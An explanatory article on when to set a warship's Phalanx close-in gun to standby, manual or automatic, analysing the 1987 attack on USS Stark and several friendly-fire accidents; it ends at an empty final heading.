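# When to switch a warship's close-in guns to automatic: readiness against the risk of hitting friends

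## What do standby, manual and automatic mean on a ship's close-in gun?

A close-in gun is a rapid-fire, radar-guided gun that defends one warship at very short range, mostly against missiles that have got past the ship's other weapons. The main example is the American Phalanx. It can find, track and shoot at a missile without a human order, and the crew chooses whether to let it. The choice is difficult because the speed needed to stop a missile also lets the gun hit a friendly aircraft before anyone can intervene. In the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*, Captain Glenn Brindel, whose frigate USS Stark was hit by two Iraqi missiles in 1987, said that his crew normally kept the gun out of automatic because it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile.

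The argument for letting the gun fire on its own is speed. According to *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025), an article for the Navy laboratory that tests these guns, the Navy created the weapon to respond faster than a person can. The advantages and drawbacks of each setting depend on which steps the machine performs and which it leaves to the crew.

### How the gun works

Phalanx puts a six-barreled 20 mm gun, a search radar and a tracking radar on a single mount. The mount also carries its own computer, so it needs little from the rest of the ship beyond electricity and cooling water. An operator can control it from the remote control panel in the combat information center, the room where the crew runs the ship's sensors and weapons, or from the local control panel near the mount. *Close-In Weapons Subsystem*, a Navy training text, describes the whole system as the weapon and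 these two panels.

The second panel can keep the gun usable when the crew has to leave the combat information center. Fire eventually drove Stark's crew out of theirs, and Darwin (1988), in *U.S.S. 'Stark' Battle Damage and Fire Protection Lessons Learned*, reported that the close-in gun, under local control, was then the only part of the ship's combat system that still worked.

Every engagement follows the same steps, which *Close-In Weapon System Radar*, a text for the Navy technicians who maintain this equipment, lists as search, detection, tracking, threat evaluation, firing and kill assessment. The search radar detects a contact and measures its bearing, range, speed, heading and altitude. If the computer finds that these figures meet its criteria for a threat, the mount turns toward the contact and the tracking radar takes over at roughly 4.5 nautical miles (8 km). The tracking radar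 covers a much smaller patch of sky but measures the contact far more precisely. The computer then waits for the moment when a hit is most likely.

Once the gun is firing, the radar tracks both the target and the outgoing rounds, and the computer corrects the aim to bring the two together. The Federation of American Scientists' reference page *MK 15 Phalanx Close-In Weapons System (CIWS)* calls this closed-loop fire control. The system then assesses whether it has destroyed the target and ceases fire.

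Distances are less certain because the Navy classifies the gun's range. NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx*, a detailed page on an enthusiasts' reference site, says the 1988 version ranks the first six threats at about 10,000 yards (9.1 km) and engages at 4,000 yards (3.7 km), but also gives a maximum effective range of only 1,625 yards (1.5 km). The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark’s Failure to Detect Missile* put the killing distance at about a mile. By any of these figures, the gun engages a missile only in the last stretch of its flight.

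The computer uses only a contact's motion to decide whether it is a threat. It discards a contact that is moving away from the ship. If a contact is approaching but not heading straight in, the computer works out whether it could still turn and hit the ship. The contact's speed must also fall between a minimum and a maximum, which the operator can adjust within limits. The basic gun does not use IFF (identification friend or foe), the radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, so a friendly jet flying low and fast toward the ship can meet the same criteria as a missile.

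### What each mode leaves to a human

The table sets the steps against the three settings.

| Step | Standby | Manual mode | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search and detect | Crew, using the ship's other sensors; the gun's radar may also search | Gun | Gun |
| Track and judge the threat | Crew, using the ship's other sensors | Gun | Gun |
| Fire | Nobody, until someone changes the mode | Operator, once the gun recommends it | Gun, unless an operator stops it |
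| Assess the kill | Does not arise | Gun | Gun |

On standby, the gun has power and looks ready, but it cannot engage anything until a person changes its mode. It is not entirely clear whether its radar searches for targets in the meantime. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark report*, a 1988 article in the institute's journal *Proceedings*, describes Stark's gun as beginning to search even on standby. The same article also describes the gun as turned off that evening, so it is weak evidence for any general rule. If the radar does search on standby, that might save a moment when the crew changes mode.

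People also confuse standby and manual in ordinary speech. Brindel told reporters that his gun had been in manual, but the Navy's formal investigation, released by the Navy Office of the Judge Advocate General (2018), found that it was in standby throughout the attack and recorded that nobody had switched it to manual. Saying that a ship's gun "was not in automatic" therefore leaves unclear how far it was from firing.

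The name "manual" is also slightly misleading, because the machine finds the target, aims the gun and displays a "recommend fire" indication. The operator decides only whether to fire, starting from the machine's assessment that the contact is a threat.

The value of this check depends on what else the operator knows. The gun's recommendation is based on the contact's motion. An operator who has heard that a friendly aircraft is returning on that bearing can use the pause to hold fire, but one who has heard nothing adds little except delay. The current version of the gun, Block 1B, first went to sea in 1999. It has an electro-optical sensor, in effect a stabilized camera, that lets the operator see some targets, which Stark's operators could not do from their gun's display.

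In automatic mode the human decisions come earlier. People decide that the ship's situation justifies the setting, may adjust the speed limits, and put the gun into the mode. The computer program then picks the target, engages it and judges the result. A person may watch and intervene, but the gun does not need anyone's agreement to fire. In a later version, the ship's command system can control the gun's mode, so the human decision comes even earlier, in the instructions the crew has given that system.

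Manual is the more cautious setting to leave a gun in, but a crew caught in standby can fire sooner by switching to automatic. In automatic, someone changes the setting and the gun does the rest. Manual requires at least two human actions, because after someone changes the setting and the gun finds and tracks a target, someone must also give the order to fire.

Crews outside the United States whose ships carry the Phalanx have the same switch. NavWeaps counted about 900 Phalanx systems in 22 navies by February 2007. Kunstmann writes that most large modern warships carry some kind of close-in weapon, which may fire shells, missiles or both.

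### Stopping the gun

*Close-In Weapon System Radar* describes a manual override that lets the operator make the gun break off from a target even in automatic mode. When people say that a human supervises the gun in automatic, they mean that the operator has this override.

An operator's objection is most useful while the gun is tracking a contact but has not yet fired. Against missiles and aircraft the gun fires 4,500 rounds a minute, or 75 a second, according to *MK 15*, the U.S. Navy's public fact file. FAS gives the burst settings as 60 rounds, 100 rounds or continuous fire. At the full rate, a 60-round burst lasts 0.8 seconds and a 100-round burst about 1.3 seconds, so an operator who first notices a mistake when the gun starts to fire will usually be stopping the second burst. To object in time, the operator has to be watching the panel and know what the contact is.

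Often the person who knows is somebody else, perhaps an officer across the room or a controller on another ship. That person has to speak. The American services share a vocabulary for this, set out in the Air Land Sea Application Center's *Multiservice Brevity Codes* (2002):

- "Hold fire" is an emergency order to stop firing on a target, and it includes destroying any missiles already on their way.
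- "Cease fire" means stop firing or do not start, but keep tracking and let weapons in flight finish their interception.
- "Cease engagement" halts the firing sequence against one particular target, and guided missiles in flight carry on.

These orders differ mainly in how they treat weapons already in flight, which matters a lot for a guided missile but hardly at all for a gun, because nobody can call back a shell. All three are also spoken to a person. When the gun is in automatic, "hold fire" has no effect until an operator hears it, understands which target it refers to and uses the override.

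### Who is on watch

The captain is responsible for how the ship fights but cannot be in the combat information center day and night, so a tactical action officer stands in. *Division Officer Training*, a Navy school sheet hosted by FAS, defines this officer as the captain's representative for the use of weapons and the defense of the ship. The captain must designate each tactical action officer in writing and usually grants them authority to release weapons. An officer who can lawfully order fire is therefore normally in the center when a missile appears.

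On frigates of Stark's class, the weapons control officer sits between that officer and the weapons, and passes engagement and firing orders to the gun and missile teams by voice or through the ship's tactical computer system. Larger ships call this post ship's weapons coordinator. The gun operator, an enlisted technician at the panel, is last in the chain. Early Phalanx mounts had a standing crew of three, according to NavWeaps, and later ones may have one person at a monitoring station.

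On paper, an order to change the gun's mode might pass from the tactical action officer to the weapons control officer to the operator. Actual watches have fewer people. On Stark, one junior officer was both weapons control officer and combat information center watch officer, and one technician was in charge of both a fire-control radar and the close-in gun. With so few people, one person leaving the room can mean that nobody is there to relay or carry out the order, so the gun stays in whatever mode it was in.

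Who is in charge of the combat information center also changes between peace and war. In peacetime steaming, it is the combat information center watch officer, who manages the flow of information. In wartime steaming, or when the whole crew goes to battle stations, the tactical action officer takes charge. A ship patrolling near another country's war does not fit neatly into either category, and the category used affects whether the person in charge is there to fight the ship or to maintain its picture of the surroundings.

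### Readiness conditions and warning colors

Navies describe how ready a crew is with numbered conditions. Condition I is general quarters, with everyone at battle stations, which a crew can't keep up for long. Condition III is sustainable, and Darwin defines it as one-third of the crew at battle stations at all times and as a normal state for wartime steaming. It should still leave the ship able to fight at short notice. In the U.S. Naval Institute's article, it means that every weapon and sensor station is staffed, but with fewer people and less depth than at general quarters.

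*Part B* of a US Army course on air defense describes a separate set of colors for the danger from the air. Warning White means attack is unlikely, Yellow that it is probable, and Red that it is imminent or under way. The commander in charge of air defense for the whole area normally issues the warning. Any commander below may raise the level for their own forces but not lower it. A worried captain can therefore go to Yellow while the rest of the region stays at White.

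Sailors often say the condition and the color together, as in "Condition III Yellow", and the color can change what people do at their consoles. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's account, Stark's weapons control officer did not put his console in the Yellow setup because he believed the ship was at White.

Changing the condition number or the warning color does not change the gun's mode. The condition number describes how many people are at their stations, and the color describes how likely someone thinks an attack is. The Navy also has a numbered weapon posture for how close to firing a crew keeps its weapons, which FAS's *Weapon System Postures*, a slide from the same Navy training, treats as independent of both. A ship can be at Condition III under Warning Yellow, with a qualified officer in charge and a technician at the panel, and still have its close-in gun in standby because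 the crew has no standing instruction, such as the captain's written battle orders, to change it.

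## Why did the gun on USS Stark not fire in 1987?

The close-in gun on USS Stark did not fire because it was still in standby when two Iraqi missiles hit the ship, killing 37 men. Captain Glenn Brindel's worry about hitting friendly aircraft could explain why the gun was not in automatic, but it does not explain why it was not in manual.

Most of the detail about that night comes from the Navy's formal investigation, which Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led in Bahrain in the weeks after the attack. The U.S. Navy (2018) released a copy that gives the findings of fact, with gaps, but blacks out the investigators' opinions. A few of those opinions survive in press reports and in the U.S. Naval Institute's 1988 article, which quoted an unclassified version from 1987. Judgments about how much each failure mattered therefore rest largely on inference.

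### The evening of 17 May

Iran and Iraq were at war, and Iraqi aircraft regularly flew down the Persian Gulf to attack shipping. Stark was in international waters, outside the war zones the two countries had declared. It was on radar picket duty, watching the air and sea for the rest of the American force.

From about 2000 (8 p.m.), an American AWACS radar plane reported an Iraqi fighter heading south, and the destroyer USS Coontz passed the reports to Stark. Brindel stopped in the combat information center at about 2015. He told Lieutenant Basil Moncrief, the tactical action officer, to watch the aircraft closely because recent Iraqi flights had been going further south. The ship then began a full-power run to the northwest, and Brindel went up to the bridge.

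The technician who operated the close-in gun left the center at about 2050 to go to the toilet. The senior technician on watch had given him permission, but neither of them told Moncrief. The operator was still away when the missiles hit.

Brindel asked at 2055 why the ship's own radar did not show the Iraqi aircraft. The radar operators switched to a longer range setting, and at 2058 they picked up the aircraft about 70 nautical miles (130 km) away. By then Brindel had left the bridge for his cabin, and nobody told him about the contact.

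At 2102 a radar operator told Moncrief that the aircraft would pass within four nautical miles (7 km) of the ship. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the aircraft's radar also locked on to Stark for several seconds at about this time. At 2103, with the aircraft 43 nautical miles (80 km) away, the operator asked permission to radio a standard warning. Moncrief answered, "No, wait." The investigators gave the Exocet missile a nominal range of 38 nautical miles (70 km), so a warning then would have gone out before the aircraft was close enough to fire.

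The executive officer, the ship's second in command, came into the center at 2104 to discuss an administrative matter. He saw that Moncrief was busy and waited by the chart table. In the same minute the senior technician sent a seaman to find the missing gun operator.

At 2105 the aircraft turned toward Stark from 32.5 nautical miles (60 km) away. Its bearing from the ship then stayed almost constant while its range fell, which meant it was coming nearly straight in, but nobody in the center noticed.

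The pilot launched his first missile at 2107. A lookout reported a bright light on the horizon, but at first the crew took it for something on the surface. Moncrief now saw that the aircraft had turned. He had an ensign call the captain, who did not answer in his cabin and was not on the bridge. He also told the ensign to take the weapons control console, but the executive officer was sitting there and had to get up.

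At 2108 the pilot launched a second missile. Stark first radioed him at about the same time, and again shortly afterwards. A technician took about 45 seconds to run outside and arm the launchers for chaff, clouds of metal strips that confuse a missile's radar.

At 2109 the lookout called "missile inbound" over a telephone circuit. The message reached the bridge and a sailor wearing a headset in the center, but not Moncrief. The senior technician locked a fire-control radar on to the aircraft, about 10 nautical miles (19 km) away. The executive officer was telling the force commander by radio that the aircraft had locked on to Stark twice when the first missile hit. The second hit 20 to 30 seconds later. The crew had fired no weapon and launched no chaff.

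### The captain's account

Three days later Brindel told reporters that the ship's defenses had been fully operational. He said the crew was switching the gun from manual to automatic at the moment of impact, according to the Los Angeles Times.

The Navy's finding that the gun never left standby contradicts Brindel's statement, and the released findings contain no order to change the gun's mode. But the Navy blacked out several findings about the last two minutes, so somebody may have given such an order that nobody carried out. In that case, his statement would be a garbled version of something he had heard, since he was not in the room at the time according to the Navy's timeline.

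Accounts also conflict on where the captain was. He told reporters that he was in the combat information center during the raid, but Sharp's team found that he was in his cabin until the first missile hit. An officer leaving the center saw him come out of his stateroom, and he entered the center just before the second missile struck. His statement may therefore be true for the second hit, but not for the minutes when someone could still have readied the gun.

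The Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers* reports that Brindel told congressional investigators he was in his quarters. This fits the Navy's version, but the account is odd because Sharp's team recorded that the officers under investigation declined to make statements to the congressional staff who came to Bahrain. He may have spoken to them later. His quarters are still much the better supported location, since the evidence includes his own testimony to the Navy.

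Brindel also said that two to three minutes passed between the second radio warning and the lookout's sighting of the missile. On the Navy's timeline, the second warning, the sighting and the first hit all fall within about a minute. Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Claims Stark Violated War Zone, Pentagon Says* (1987), which covers a separate joint inquiry with Iraq, also puts the second warning in the last minute or so before the first hit. The first missile was already in the air when Stark first called the pilot, so Brindel's version wrongly suggests that the ship challenged him in good time.

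The finding that the gun was in standby also helps explain why no alarm sounded, which puzzled officials in the first week. Sources told the Los Angeles Times that even in manual, the gun's radar should have sounded an alarm early enough for the crew to fire. There is much less reason to expect an alarm from a gun in standby.

Accounts also differ on whether the gun was off or in standby, which affects how late the crew could still have used it. In the U.S. Naval Institute's account, the gun was off that evening until Moncrief put it in standby at about 2108. Sharp's team found that it was in standby throughout. Thompson, in *Frigate's weapons turned off?*, quoted a Navy spokesman who said that the gun could fire within five seconds if it had power, but would need five to six minutes if it was off. If the gun was off when the aircraft turned in at 2105, the crew was already too late to use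 it. If it was in standby, one person at the panel might have made it ready even after the first launch. The finding of standby deserves more weight because Sharp's team cross-examined the watch and listed an exhibit to support it.

### An aircraft that everyone assumed was friendly

The watch knew where the aircraft was for most of the evening but didn't believe it would attack. The AWACS crew reported it to Stark as "assumed friendly, assumed Iraqi". The United States leaned toward Iraq in the war, and Iraqi aircraft flew over American warships every day and had never attacked one. Sharp's team found that Moncrief gave little or no credence to the possibility of an indiscriminate attack. He and others assumed the aircraft would pass no closer than 11 nautical miles (20 km), and the watch organized itself to collect data for a report it would have to file afterwards.

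In February a briefer told Stark's officers that a deliberate attack on an American warship was unlikely, but that indiscriminate attack was a significant danger. Shortly before the patrol, the ship received a message that Iraqi flights of this type had reached the central Gulf and would probably continue. It received another about a possible indiscriminate attack, and Brindel attended an intelligence briefing on the subject the day before he sailed. On the evening of the attack, Coontz repeatedly described the aircraft as flying a "ship attack profile", the pattern Iraqi pilots used when hunting ships. Stark's crew seems to have taken this to mean that other ships were in danger.

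The rules of engagement, which set out when and how a ship could use force, allowed Stark to fire before it was hit. According to Sharp's findings, they gave a captain the right and the responsibility to take all possible measures to protect the ship, including against an imminent attack, and stated that the naval force did not intend to absorb a first attack. Ships were to ask an approaching aircraft for its identity and intentions, repeat the request, warn it, and then do something to attract its attention if it did not answer. An early report, The Christian Science Monitor's *Attack on Stark shows US military isn't 'trigger-happy'*, described the rules more narrowly, saying that the ship had to be sure it was under fire before it could shoot back.

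Brindel was more accurate when he said that he could fire on an aircraft only if it showed hostile intent. Even so, the released rules did not require him to wait for hostile intent before making a radio call, turning the ship or switching to manual. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, Sharp concluded that the rules were sufficient for Stark to warn the aircraft and defend itself. The assumption about Iraqi aircraft probably did more harm than any other cause, because it explains why a watch with a good radar track let 11 minutes pass without preparing to fight.

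The captain and the watch also had different ideas of how alert the ship was. Brindel believed it was in Condition III Yellow, while Moncrief, the ensign and a senior radar operator all believed it was in Condition III White. Brindel could therefore go to his cabin thinking he had left a more alert team on watch than he had. The mix-up helps explain why the weapons control console was not set up, but even if the watch had known the ship was in Yellow, that alone would not have taken the gun out of standby.

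### Empty consoles and a silenced alarm

Two of the positions needed to fight the ship were vacant when the aircraft began its attack run. The technician who operated the gun had left about a quarter of an hour earlier, and the ensign doubling as weapons control officer did not sit down at the weapons console until after the first missile launch.

The missing operator is the most direct reason that nobody touched the gun's controls, but it isn't a complete explanation. The senior technician was in the room, and Sharp's team named both him and Moncrief as not having brought the gun to manual. But he was trying to do two people's jobs when the ship needed both done at once, because he was also working the fire-control radar and, in the last two minutes, was using it to find the aircraft and lock on.

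Brindel had also authorized the executive officer in writing to direct the tactical action officer in an emergency, and even to relieve him. The executive officer spent about five minutes in the center but did not find out what was happening. He later told the investigators, in effect, that he had seen nothing wrong with the watch's response.

Stark also had a receiver that detected radar signals from aircraft and missiles and could sound an alarm for an incoming missile. The U.S. Naval Institute reported that the receiver's main operator had turned the sound off. He said the alarm went off too easily and distracted him from his other work. Neither operator saw a missile warning on the screen.

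It is hard to know how much difference this made. The receiver's library included the Exocet, but its software may have been flawed or out of date, in which case no alarm would have sounded. The operators did detect the aircraft's radar locking on to the ship, which was a serious warning. An alarm at the right moment might still have prompted someone to go to the gun panel, and Moncrief needed that help because the lookout's call never reached him. In automatic, the gun would have depended much less on the crew receiving a warning and acting on it.

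### The condition of the gun

Brindel's claim that the defenses were fully operational was overstated. The gun had intermittently failed one of its routine tests, and investigators later traced the fault to a badly connected wire in the circuit that measures the gun's elevation. The fault was still there when Stark sailed on 17 May.

Brindel and the head of the combat systems department knew about the test failures but did not send the Navy a formal report of defective equipment. Brindel explained that his combat systems officer had told him the gun worked in "battle short", a setting that keeps equipment running despite faults that would normally shut it down, and that the part they suspected was on order. Unnamed technicians had told newspapers that the ship left port with a Phalanx that needed an unavailable part, and a Pentagon official said he had no evidence of this. The findings partly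 support the technicians' account, although the part was not the real problem.

The crew was also overdue to test-fire the gun. Crews test-fire a Phalanx before relying on it, to check that the rounds go where its computer calculates they will. Stark had last done this on 22 March, eight weeks before the attack. Some of the crew wrongly believed that they could fire for practice or calibration only in an area approved for gunnery.

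The wiring fault and the missed calibration did not keep the gun silent on 17 May, because nobody tried to fire it. They do affect whether it would have hit anything. The U.S. Naval Institute found no evidence that the gun was out of action, and a gun with an intermittent fault may still work well on a given night. A captain could reasonably have had some confidence in it, but less than Brindel expressed in public.

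The direction of the attack is a more serious difficulty. The missiles came from 30 degrees to the left of the bow. Frigates of this class carry their one Phalanx gun toward the stern, so the ship's own structure blocks its view forward. The U.S. Naval Institute judged that the missiles were near the limit of the gun's firing arc and may have flown along the edge of its blind zone.

Turning the ship would have brought the gun and other weapons to bear, and the crew could have done it without deciding whether the aircraft was hostile. Sharp's team found that Stark instead held the same course from first radar contact until both missiles had hit.

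### What USS Coontz did three days earlier

On 14 May an Iraqi Mirage approached USS Coontz, the destroyer that later relayed the reports about Stark's attacker. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the crew radioed the aircraft to identify itself when it came within 39 miles. While they waited for an answer, they turned the ship broadside so that its weapons could be aimed at the aircraft, put an anti-aircraft missile on the launcher and armed the chaff. The Iraqi pilot never turned toward the ship.

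Coontz's crew were in the same waters, faced the same air force, and had the same reasons to think the aircraft harmless. They still prepared to fight, and did so without firing at anyone. This weakens the claim that Stark had to be passive to avoid shooting at Iraqi aircraft, since a crew could speak politely by radio while keeping a missile loaded on the launch rail.

Coontz faced an easier test than Stark because the Mirage it met did not turn toward it. Nobody can tell whether the ship's preparations deterred the pilot or he had never meant to attack. The U.S. Naval Institute's account is good evidence that a ship in the Gulf could raise its readiness in May 1987. But it omits what Coontz did with its close-in weapons, so it provides no evidence about whether automatic mode was wise.

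Stark's crew had not usually taken such steps. The ship's reports to its commander indicated that it had not locked a fire-control radar on to any aircraft since joining the force.

### Who took the blame

The House Armed Services Committee also investigated the attack. Its *Report on the staff investigation into the Iraqi attack* (1987) came out in June, before the Navy released its own conclusions. *Robertson avoided combat vets say* (1987), a Stars and Stripes news page, reports that the committee's chairman, Representative Les Aspin, blamed errors of omission by both the ship and the pilot. The pilot had not checked his target visually or made a serious effort to monitor the emergency radio frequencies. Aspin called the report preliminary because the committee had been unable to talk to Stark's top officers.

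Aspin's two main criticisms of the ship were that Stark should have warned the aircraft much sooner and should have turned broadside, according to Time's *Those Who Cannot Remember the Past…* (2012), a reporter's collection of his old stories on the attack. Aviation Week (1987) reported in a headline that the committee faulted tactics instead of equipment. That conclusion fits the timeline well, though the committee's staff did not have the officers' testimony that Sharp's team had.

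The Navy was harsher. Time's extracts from the declassified version describe the loss of the ship's fighting capabilities as a "total collapse". The U.S. Naval Institute quoted Sharp's opinion that Brindel had "failed to provide combat-oriented leadership". In June the Navy relieved Brindel, Moncrief and the executive officer of their posts. A Navy review recommended courts-martial for Brindel and Moncrief, who faced charges of dereliction of duty.

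Admiral Frank Kelso, who commanded the Atlantic Fleet, chose a lesser proceeding and gave the two men letters of reprimand. Brindel retired at the lower rank of commander, which cost him about $100,000 in retirement pay over his expected lifetime, and Moncrief resigned. Both accepted in writing that they were accountable for the ship's inadequate protection. Kelso said he was lenient because the attack had come from an unlikely source, the officers had shown great courage in saving the ship afterwards, and long trials would have added to the families' grief.

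In the Los Angeles Times' *Brindel Quoted*, Brindel complained that the Navy's investigation "didn't go high enough". He had a point about its scope, since the Chief of Naval Operations wrote that the report rightly concentrated on Stark and that the Navy was examining larger questions about the chain of command separately. The U.S. Naval Institute also suggested that the briefings may have encouraged general restraint, because a rash shot at an Iraqi aircraft would have been a diplomatic disaster. But Coontz's crew served under the same commanders, so it is hard to place most of the blame higher up the chain.

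### How far the fear of hitting friends explains it

A week after the attack, Harry Summers, a retired Army colonel and military writer, made the strongest case for Brindel in *Stark Tragedy* (1987). He argued that strict rules and frequent friendly flights made it correct to keep the gun in manual, and that a captain who put it in automatic would have been derelict. He added that Brindel had at most about 60 seconds to overcome all previous experience, warn the crew and switch the gun to automatic.

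The risk of hitting friendly aircraft is a reasonable argument against routinely using automatic mode in crowded skies, though industry sources disputed it at the time. They told reporters that a crew can program the gun to search only for objects moving at missile speed. That setting protects fast jets less than slow aircraft, so it weakens the case for caution but doesn't eliminate it.

The larger problem is that Summers defended a setting that Stark was not using. He wrote before the Navy had established that the gun was in standby. A gun in manual still needs an operator to fire it, so fear of fratricide (firing on friendly forces by mistake) gives a captain no good reason to prefer standby. Summers's 60 seconds also came at the end of a much longer period. The crew had the aircraft on radar for 11 minutes before the first hit and had known of it for about an hour before that.

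Brindel later gave a broader version of the explanation. In a 1988 interview that Time reprinted, he said that an American warship had nearly shot down an Iranian airliner in about 1985. He said that the Navy had drilled this into every captain in the Gulf and that senior officials had urged extreme restraint. The reporter could not immediately confirm the incident with the Navy. Brindel spoke the day after news broke that USS Vincennes had shot down an airliner, and he had his own reputation to defend.

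His account may well be true, and it would help explain why nobody wanted to fire at the Mirage. It does much less to explain why the crew took other steps too late or not at all. They could have warned the pilot by radio, turned the ship, armed the chaff and fetched the gun operator back to his panel without endangering anyone. Reluctance to shoot should have given Moncrief more reason to warn the pilot early, since a pilot who learns that he is approaching an American ship may turn away.

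Fear of fratricide explains why Stark's gun was not normally in automatic, and it probably made the force more cautious. But it is a poor explanation for why the gun was in standby and the watch was so unprepared. A better explanation is that the watch did not think the ship was in danger.

### Whether automatic mode would have saved the ship

Automatic mode would have removed several of the failures that night, because the gun would not have needed the missing operator, the ensign at his console or the lookout's message. The gun was also facing the kind of target it was built for, two missiles arriving separately from one direction. The U.S. Naval Institute judged that the gun might have countered both if it had been in automatic and the ship had turned broadside.

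The risk to friends would have been small in this case. The Mirage was still about 10 nautical miles (19 km) away when the first missile was about to hit, well outside the gun's range, and the released findings report no other aircraft close to the ship. But the watch could not have been sure of that in advance, and a captain who leaves the gun in automatic every night is also responsible for the nights when friends may be within range.

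The condition about turning is the main reason for doubt. On the course Stark held, the ship itself may have partly or wholly hidden the missiles from the gun, which could not have fired through it on any setting. The wiring fault and the missed calibration make it slightly less likely still that the gun would have stopped the missiles. The House committee's staff thought Stark could have made a hit less likely but could not have ruled one out.

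Even if the gun had stopped one missile, the other would have badly damaged the ship. The U.S. Naval Institute attributed the casualties to the second missile, which exploded. Sharp's team found that the first did more damage, although its warhead did not explode, because it carried burning propellant further inside the hull. Either could have killed many of the crew, so the gun would have had to destroy one and then find and destroy the other within about half a minute.

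On this evidence, automatic mode alone would have given Stark some chance, perhaps not a good one, and adding a prompt turn would have improved that chance considerably. But the crew had to make the turn, so someone in the combat information center still had to notice that the aircraft was coming toward them.

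## What can an automatic gun hit by mistake?

Captain Brindel feared that Stark's gun, left in automatic, might shoot at a friendly aircraft. The gun's design makes that possible, but no well-documented case is public. Close-in guns have hit friendly forces in at least three known accidents, and only one of the guns was definitely in automatic. That gun fired at a decoy in 1991 and hit a battleship, but hurt nobody. In 1989 a gun killed an officer on a nearby ship during target practice, and in 1996 a Japanese destroyer shot down an American aircraft after an officer gave the order to fire.

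### Friendly aircraft flying toward the ship

Friendly aircraft are most at risk when they fly low and fast toward the ship, as a jet may when returning to a nearby aircraft carrier. Aircraft patrolling more than a few kilometres away are out of the gun's range.

An automatic gun can point at friendly aircraft. *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* (Newdick, 2021) included a video of a Phalanx on USS Germantown aiming itself at an American Harrier jet during an operational test. Pointing at an aircraft does not mean the gun would fire on it, and a test may use settings that a crew would not choose on patrol.

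A helicopter coming in to land flies straight at the ship, but it may be too slow to meet the gun's minimum speed for a target. The helicopter is more likely to meet that minimum if the crew lowers it to shoot slow drones, which the current version of the gun is meant to do.

Manual mode would prevent this kind of accident whenever the operator knows that the aircraft is friendly. It would not help if the operator also mistook the aircraft for a threat, as crews firing longer-range missiles have done. USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew made several errors, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that people on that cruiser had taken the jet for an enemy missile.

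A Phalanx is publicly known to have shot down only one friendly aircraft, an American A-6E attack aircraft that was towing a target for it. The Japanese destroyer Yūgiri hit the plane instead of the target on 4 June 1996, during an exercise west of Hawaii. Both men aboard ejected, and Yūgiri's crew rescued them. According to The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996), an official Japanese inquiry found that the gunnery officer had given the order to fire before anyone contacted the aircraft to confirm its position, and faulted the captain for not noticing the mistake.

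This exercise was dangerous because the aircraft came within range before the target it was towing. The two follow much the same path, so the aircraft can meet the same criteria for engagement. Yūgiri's crew had to identify the aircraft, let it pass and only then engage the target, in a drill meant to test how fast they could respond.

They may have had little time between the aircraft and the target. Newdick gives the aircraft's speed as 340 knots (630 km/h) and reports that American officials put the target about 2.5 miles (4 km) behind it, so the target would have followed about 23 seconds later. A Japanese defense official said the cable was only 100 metres long, which would have left about half a second. The longer cable is more plausible, because the inquiry blamed an early order and nobody could have timed an order to within half a second. Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence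 # 57173* (2009), a user-written entry, gives an even longer distance of 5.5 to 6 km.

### Decoys and falling wreckage

A ship under missile attack releases chaff around itself, and a neighboring ship's gun may detect the cloud. The danger is greatest when the cloud lies between two friendly ships, because a gun firing at it is also firing toward the ship on the other side.

An automatic gun can hit a friendly ship, as happened off Kuwait on 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War. The battleship USS Missouri launched chaff, and the Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett, two to three miles (about 3 to 5 km) away, fired a quick burst at the chaff. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Friendly-fire Incidents*, the gun was in automatic and malfunctioned. Missouri's former executive officer estimated that four rounds hit the ship. Three left dents, and one went through thin metal and a guest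 cabin. Nobody was hurt, and no order to fire is reported.

The Department never explained the malfunction. Its earlier *Friendly Fire Incident Descriptions* called it an "anomaly", and its investigators were studying exposure to depleted uranium rather than how the gun behaved. The Department may have treated the burst as a fault because a drifting cloud moves slowly and the minimum speed limit should exclude it.

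It is also unclear whether a real missile was in the air. The Department places the burst during an Iraqi attack in which the British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot down a missile. *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* (Parken, 2023) places it later the same day, after Gloucester had left. In this account, HMS Exeter saw smoke from an oil well that Iraqi troops had blown up and warned the other ships that a missile was probably coming. Missouri launched chaff, and Jarrett's gun, which the crew had already put in automatic, fired at the chaff.

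If Parken is right, the gun was not protecting anyone when it fired. The crew still had good reason to have it in automatic, because one of the missiles in the real attack had fallen between Missouri and Jarrett, according to a Navy summary from the U.S. Department of Defense.

Using automatic mode when chaff is in the air does not always end this badly. Parken writes that Missouri's crew switched its four Phalanx guns from standby to automatic during the real attack, in which the ship also launched countermeasures, and that none of the guns fired. This may be partly because chaff moves away from the ship that launches it, and the gun discards contacts that are moving away. The same chaff may be moving toward another ship on that side.

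In manual mode, Jarrett's operator would have had a chance to recognize the chaff, especially if Missouri had announced the launch by radio. But the operator would also have been expecting a missile, and the panel would have displayed a recommendation to fire. Manual mode would probably have made the accident less likely, but it might not have prevented it.

Falling wreckage creates a similar problem. A drone or missile that the gun has just hit may keep coming toward the ship for a while, so it can still look like a threat. As the wreck drops, the gun follows it down, and the line of fire moves toward the surface, where other ships are.

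On 11 October 1989, the cargo ship USS El Paso was firing its Phalanx at a target drone about 80 miles (130 km) southeast of Norfolk, Virginia. The gun hit the drone, then engaged it again as it fell. Rounds struck the bridge of the assault ship USS Iwo Jima, killing its navigator, Lieutenant Commander Timothy Kirtley, and injuring another sailor. The Navy confirmed that the rounds came from El Paso's gun, but there appears to be no public official finding on which mode the gun was in or what its operator did.

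The gun seems to have been in automatic during the second engagement, since a person watching the drone fall would have had little reason to shoot at it again, but this is only an inference. In manual, an operator might have held fire the second time if the gun had stopped and needed a new order. If it had kept firing because its computer had not yet counted the drone as destroyed, the operator would have had to notice and intervene within a second or two.

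### Rounds that miss

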